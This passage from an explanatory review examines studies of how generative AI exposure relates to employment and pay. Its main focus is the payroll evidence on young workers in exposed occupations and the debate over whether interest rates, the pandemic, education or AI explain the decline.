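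The evidence so far suggests that exposure shouldn't be dismissed. Hampole and colleagues found that higher average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's jobs about twice as much as concentrating exposure in a few tasks raised it, although growth at the firms that adopted AI offset most of the losses. The theories disagree mainly about how long the bottlenecks will last. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040.

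## Employment and pay in exposed occupations

In theory, an exposed occupation could shrink, grow or change, so researchers use employment records to see which has happened. Most use difference-in-differences, comparing how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### What the comparison assumes

Suppose employment grows by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 10 percent in the least exposed. AI caused the full six-point gap only if the exposed occupations would have grown by 10 percent without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups grew at the same rate before 2022. If the exposed group was already growing more slowly, part of the gap continues an older trend.

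Other events may also have hurt exposed occupations at about the same time. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list several from 2022: the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate increases in four decades, technology firms cut back after a pandemic hiring boom, and a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ. All of these probably affected office jobs more than manual ones.

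The method also assumes that AI does not affect less exposed occupations. If there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second because firms no longer need them, employment falls by 10 percent in the first group and rises by 10 percent in the second. The gap is 20 percentage points, although everyone still has a job, so it does not measure how many jobs were lost. Its size also depends on which AI model rated the tasks or which usage log the exposure score is based on.

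### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known comparison, uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It matched the job titles of millions of workers to exposure scores and tracked employment by age. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent.

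Their main estimate, a 16 percent relative decline for the young workers, comes from comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a firm freezes all hiring because its sales are falling, the freeze affects both kinds of job and drops out of the comparison.

The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. The data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout.

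| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −1.9% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

By the new headline figure, young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. It fell from an index of 100 to 89, and keeping pace would have raised it to 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Exposed jobs made up 57 percent of this age group's employment in 2022, so their decline cut the group's total by about 6 percent, and growth in other jobs made up about 4 percentage points of that.

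Workers over 25 show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread displacement. Since 22- to 25-year-olds are less than a tenth of the sample, even a large change among them has little effect on the total.

The 16 and 19 percent figures measure different things, so the change between them doesn't show how fast the gap is growing. By the new measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The older within-firm comparison has become less certain. In the study's first version, from August 2025, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 11 percent relative to the least exposed. With the same rules and the latest data, the decline is about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. In the next most exposed fifth, the decline is still about 12 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had meanwhile improved how they match job titles to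 exposure scores, and they found that this affected the within-firm results more than the simple comparison.

The decline in employment came through reduced hiring. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. Employers seem to have left vacancies unfilled, so a study of layoffs could miss the decline.

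### Use that automates and use that augments

Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. This finding depends on labels from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude classifies each conversation as automation, augmentation or neither, according to how the user works with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by the share of each label among the conversations related to them.

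They then estimated the effects of both shares and the total volume of Claude use together. The table shows the change in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a share.

| Age | Share of automating use | Share of augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
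| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Only the two largest declines, both for workers under 31, and the gain for workers aged 41 to 49 are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The volume of use made no significant difference for young workers. Newer releases of the index, which include business traffic, gave a similar decline of 8.4 points for the youngest group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this pattern their most direct evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously hurt young workers most in the occupations where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot. One would also expect this pattern if AI does the simpler work that firms used to give to juniors and helps experienced staff with the rest.

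The labels are weak support for these conclusions, though. A paralegal who hands Claude a case summary and then checks it carefully may be labeled as automating the work while keeping both the task and the job. A low augmentation share also often means that hardly anyone used Claude for the occupation. In the lowest group, the average occupation accounted for 0.01 percent of conversations. Excluding occupations with little use gave similar results, which lessens this second problem.

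Timing is a harder problem because the main results rely on Anthropic's March 2025 release, and much of the employment decline came earlier. If a firm has stopped hiring juniors, its remaining staff may hand more work to AI, so the lack of juniors could be a cause of the automated use as well as a result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested another explanation for the age pattern. They had an AI model score 7,514 job titles on codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses, and tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result remained statistically significant after they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

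### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline came too early for AI to be its main cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They examined 238 million American job adverts and found that adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

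They also doubt that firms could have reacted so quickly. In the payroll data, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy assurances for companies, did not come out until August. Late in 2023, fewer than one in ten large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

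Their third argument is that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Each older group stays the same size because it gains as many people from the group below as it loses. In line with this argument, adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate.

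Brynjolfsson and colleagues have answered some of these points and conceded others. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), they showed that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. In the August version, controlling for rate sensitivity reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

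They accepted part of the criticism about timing. Within firms, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and they think other factors explain at least some of the earlier fall. The later date makes the AI explanation more plausible in one way, because firms had had time to adopt the tools by then. But it also makes the early decline, which first drew attention to the study, poor evidence of AI's effect.

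The argument about ageing is harder to settle. Both sides agree that employers are hiring fewer young people, and a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group whatever its cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, where exposed and unexposed jobs normally take on new hires at more similar rates. They also consider job adverts unreliable evidence, because AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

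Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records and also found that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. For each month from 2015 to October 2025, they divided the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each occupation by its employment. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of claiming than other workers, but this advantage began to shrink early in 2022. Risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster.

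When Frank and colleagues allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the interest rate, they found almost no additional effect after ChatGPT's release. Without the interest rate, the same calculation shows a large one. Assuming that AI's effects began with the release can therefore be enough to produce an apparent AI effect. But high interest rates and the spread of AI overlapped for much of the period, so the data can't separate them cleanly. The claims data also cover only 22 broad occupational groups and leave out graduates who never found a first job, the group in which the payroll study finds its effect.

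Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to include those graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and the decline began months before ChatGPT was released. They were also less likely to get well-paid jobs, whether exposed or not, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

### The pandemic, education and remote work

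Payroll records show that exposed and unexposed jobs diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed office jobs did well in the pandemic, while construction and restaurant work suffered. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the first 13 points of that fall as the end of the pandemic boom and the other 17 as new. The boom had already unwound by November 2022, so a return to normal alone should have stopped there.

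Controlling for education weakens the result more than any other control does. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 to 9 points. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same control cuts it from 19 to 6 points, which is not statistically significant. The smaller figures are better estimates if the market for graduates has worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI hurts graduates because it does the kind of work they learned at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

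Whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring depends on the data used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a study by Lambert and Schindler, which used professional profiles and job adverts and found that the link largely disappeared after accounting for remote work. In the payroll data, the same calculation strengthened the link with AI exposure and weakened the link with remote work. The two results can't both be right for the whole economy, and they probably differ because each source covers different firms and workers.

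### Young workers in other records

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data but only 2 points behind in the survey. The confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero.

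The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did 7 points worse in the payroll data and 25 points better in the survey. The Census Bureau's 2024 change to its population weights explains part of the disagreement. The sources therefore support a decline in white-collar industries much better than they support a 19 percent gap nationwide.

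*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds a decline, using administrative records that link employers to employees. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell immediately after the release, when few firms had adopted the tools, which is hard to reconcile with AI as the cause. The records also classify workers by industry rather than occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed.

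Atkinson and Yamco at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They attribute it mainly to fewer people entering work directly from outside the workforce, as new graduates do, and not to layoffs. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but according to the newsletter readysaltedcode, they estimated a 14 percent fall in the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in highly exposed occupations. The rates for more and less exposed occupations moved together until 2024, which matches the later date in the payroll study's within-firm results.

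Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't avoids some problems of exposure scores. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) summarises one such study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who used the career histories of about 65 million American workers. At firms that advertised for people to bring generative AI into the business, junior employment fell about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, while senior employment showed no break in trend. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been planning to hire fewer juniors. Frank and colleagues note that across all the firms in the study, junior employment had begun to flatten in mid-2022.

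### Employment and unemployment at all ages

Studies that include workers of every age find little or no displacement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, tested whether this result depends on the exposure measure. Using the score by Felten and colleagues, they found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. The most exposed workers were also no more likely to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations.

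They then repeated the tests with four more measures. Of the five measures, the two based on ratings by AI models showed a small relative rise in unemployment of 0.2 to 0.3 points for exposed workers, and the other three did not. Unemployment rates are also poorly suited to detecting the effect that the payroll study reports, because graduates who never get a first job have no previous occupation to be counted under. The data also end more than a year before those in the latest payroll study.

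In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared 38 occupations where Microsoft's Copilot data suggest AI is most applicable with 35 where it is least applicable. From 2019 to 2024, employment grew by 4.05 percent in the first group, to 8.62 million, and fell by about 1 percent in the second.

This result depends largely on the starting year. The low-applicability group, which includes roofers and dishwashers, lost a tenth of its jobs in the pandemic and was still recovering in 2024. The order reverses if the count starts in 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Employment then grew about 6 percent in the low-applicability occupations and about 2 percent in the high-applicability ones. In 2024 employment in the high-applicability group fell slightly. Neither period isolates the effect of AI, since the first includes the pandemic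 and the second includes the recovery.

Employment also changed very differently in occupations with the same score. Proofreaders and technical writers both have an applicability score of 0.38, but from 2019 to 2024 employment of proofreaders fell by 33 percent and employment of technical writers rose by 9 percent. Employment of market research analysts, who also have a high score, grew by 27 percent, while employment of telemarketers fell by 51 percent.

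Danish data allow a stricter test than comparing occupations, because official registers can be linked to surveys of who uses AI. Researchers can then compare workplaces that employ people in the same occupation but differ in whether they use AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found precisely estimated effects of AI chatbots on workers' earnings and hours that were close to zero. Workplaces that adopted chatbots did not create or cut more jobs than others. Employment of early-career workers did decline in Denmark, but the comparison of adopting and non-adopting workplaces gave no sign that AI was the cause. This method can miss effects that reach every workplace at once, and Danish firms may respond differently from American ones.

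### Producing work and judging it

The payroll study suggests that how people use AI matters as much as how exposed their job is. Gan tests a related idea, that jobs differ in how much of the work is execution (producing a first version of something) and how much is evaluation (judging whether it is right). Programmers and mathematicians mostly execute, while underwriters and financial examiners mostly evaluate, although AI can do a similar share of the tasks in all four jobs. If AI makes first drafts easy to produce but somebody still has to approve them, jobs that are mostly drafting should shrink more.

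In an example based on Gan's model, each unit of execution needs one unit of labour, and each unit of evaluation needs half a unit that AI can't replace. A 10 percent fall in the labour needed for execution then cuts total labour by 7.5 percent in a job that is 60 percent execution, and by 5.7 percent in a job that is 40 percent execution.

An AI model scored every O\*NET task on a scale from evaluation to execution. Four people also scored a random sample of 200 tasks, and the AI's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average. The people differed from one another by about 24 points out of 100 on a typical task, so the distinction is less clear when applied to actual tasks than it is in theory.

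Gan then related these scores to employment growth in 323 groups of white-collar occupations. The table shows how many percentage points slower annual growth was in occupations that scored 10 points higher, after accounting for both measures and the amount of routine work.

| Period | Execution share | Exposure (GPT-4's 2023 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
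| 2019–2022 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in every period, with no detectable change after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations also grew more slowly in every period, and their disadvantage was larger in 2022–2025 than in the pandemic years, but not significantly larger than in 2016–2019. The columns don't show which measure matters more, because white-collar occupations differ less in execution share than in exposure, so a ten-point difference in execution share is a bigger step. Exposed office jobs have grown slowly for at least a decade, so researchers who use data starting in 2021 could easily mistake part of this trend for an effect of AI.

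Most of the pattern also comes from differences between job families, such as office support and management. When Gan compared occupations within the same family over 2019 to 2025, the effect of execution share fell by about four fifths, and neither it nor exposure remained significant. O\*NET's ratings of how much an occupation involves inspecting, monitoring and coaching predicted employment growth better than the new score.

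One result does suggest that AI reduced employment. Between 2022 and 2025, employment fell by 4.6 percent on average in white-collar occupations with both high execution and high recorded use of Claude, while it grew by 3.4 to 6.9 percent in the other combinations. But Gan could not show that the two features did more harm together than they would separately. The same occupation also didn't reliably shrink more in industries that had used more AI before 2022.

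Gan's data cover all ages, so they can't rule out a new effect on young workers. A test on survey data found no such effect, but it counted only people already in the labour force and didn't observe hiring. Gan also raises the possibility, which nobody can test yet, that hiring fewer juniors now would leave fewer capable reviewers in the 2040s if people learn to judge work by first doing it. This could happen even if the number of senior jobs holds up in the meantime.

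### Pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. In the payroll data, annual base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations at every age. The data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so they would not show a cut in those forms of pay.

Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm employs two juniors at $50,000 and two seniors at $90,000, an average of $70,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $76,700. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied people who stayed with their employer separately from new hires. Among stayers, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and young workers. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. They suggest that employers may be slow to change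 wages, or that the opposing effects on pay in Autor and Thompson's theory may cancel out.

Gan found that between 2019 and 2025, average pay grew about 1 percent more in white-collar occupations with a 10-point higher execution share, while employment grew more slowly. This fits Autor and Thompson's prediction for jobs that lose their simpler tasks, though average pay may have grown faster only because the lowest-paid people left first.

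In the Chicago study, average pay before adjusting for inflation rose by 21.7 percent from 2019 to 2024 in the high-applicability occupations and by 25 percent in the low-applicability ones. More than half of the increase in the low-applicability occupations came in 2023, when their pay rose by 13.4 percent. Broady and colleagues suggest that inflation or a shortage of manual workers may have caused that rise. Tucker found that the earnings of early-career workers grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in others.

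Frank and colleagues found a larger change in graduates' first jobs. Before December 2022, graduates who entered more exposed occupations earned more than similar graduates in less exposed ones, but afterwards this premium was about 70 percent smaller. It shrank less for graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks that AI can help with, which gives students little reason to avoid such courses. A statistical model estimated these salaries from details such as job title and employer, so the smaller premium reflects a shift towards jobs that usually pay less, and the estimates may miss changes in what a given job pays.

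Frank and colleagues also describe a second round of the Danish research, done when nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them. It still found no measurable effect on earnings. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed.
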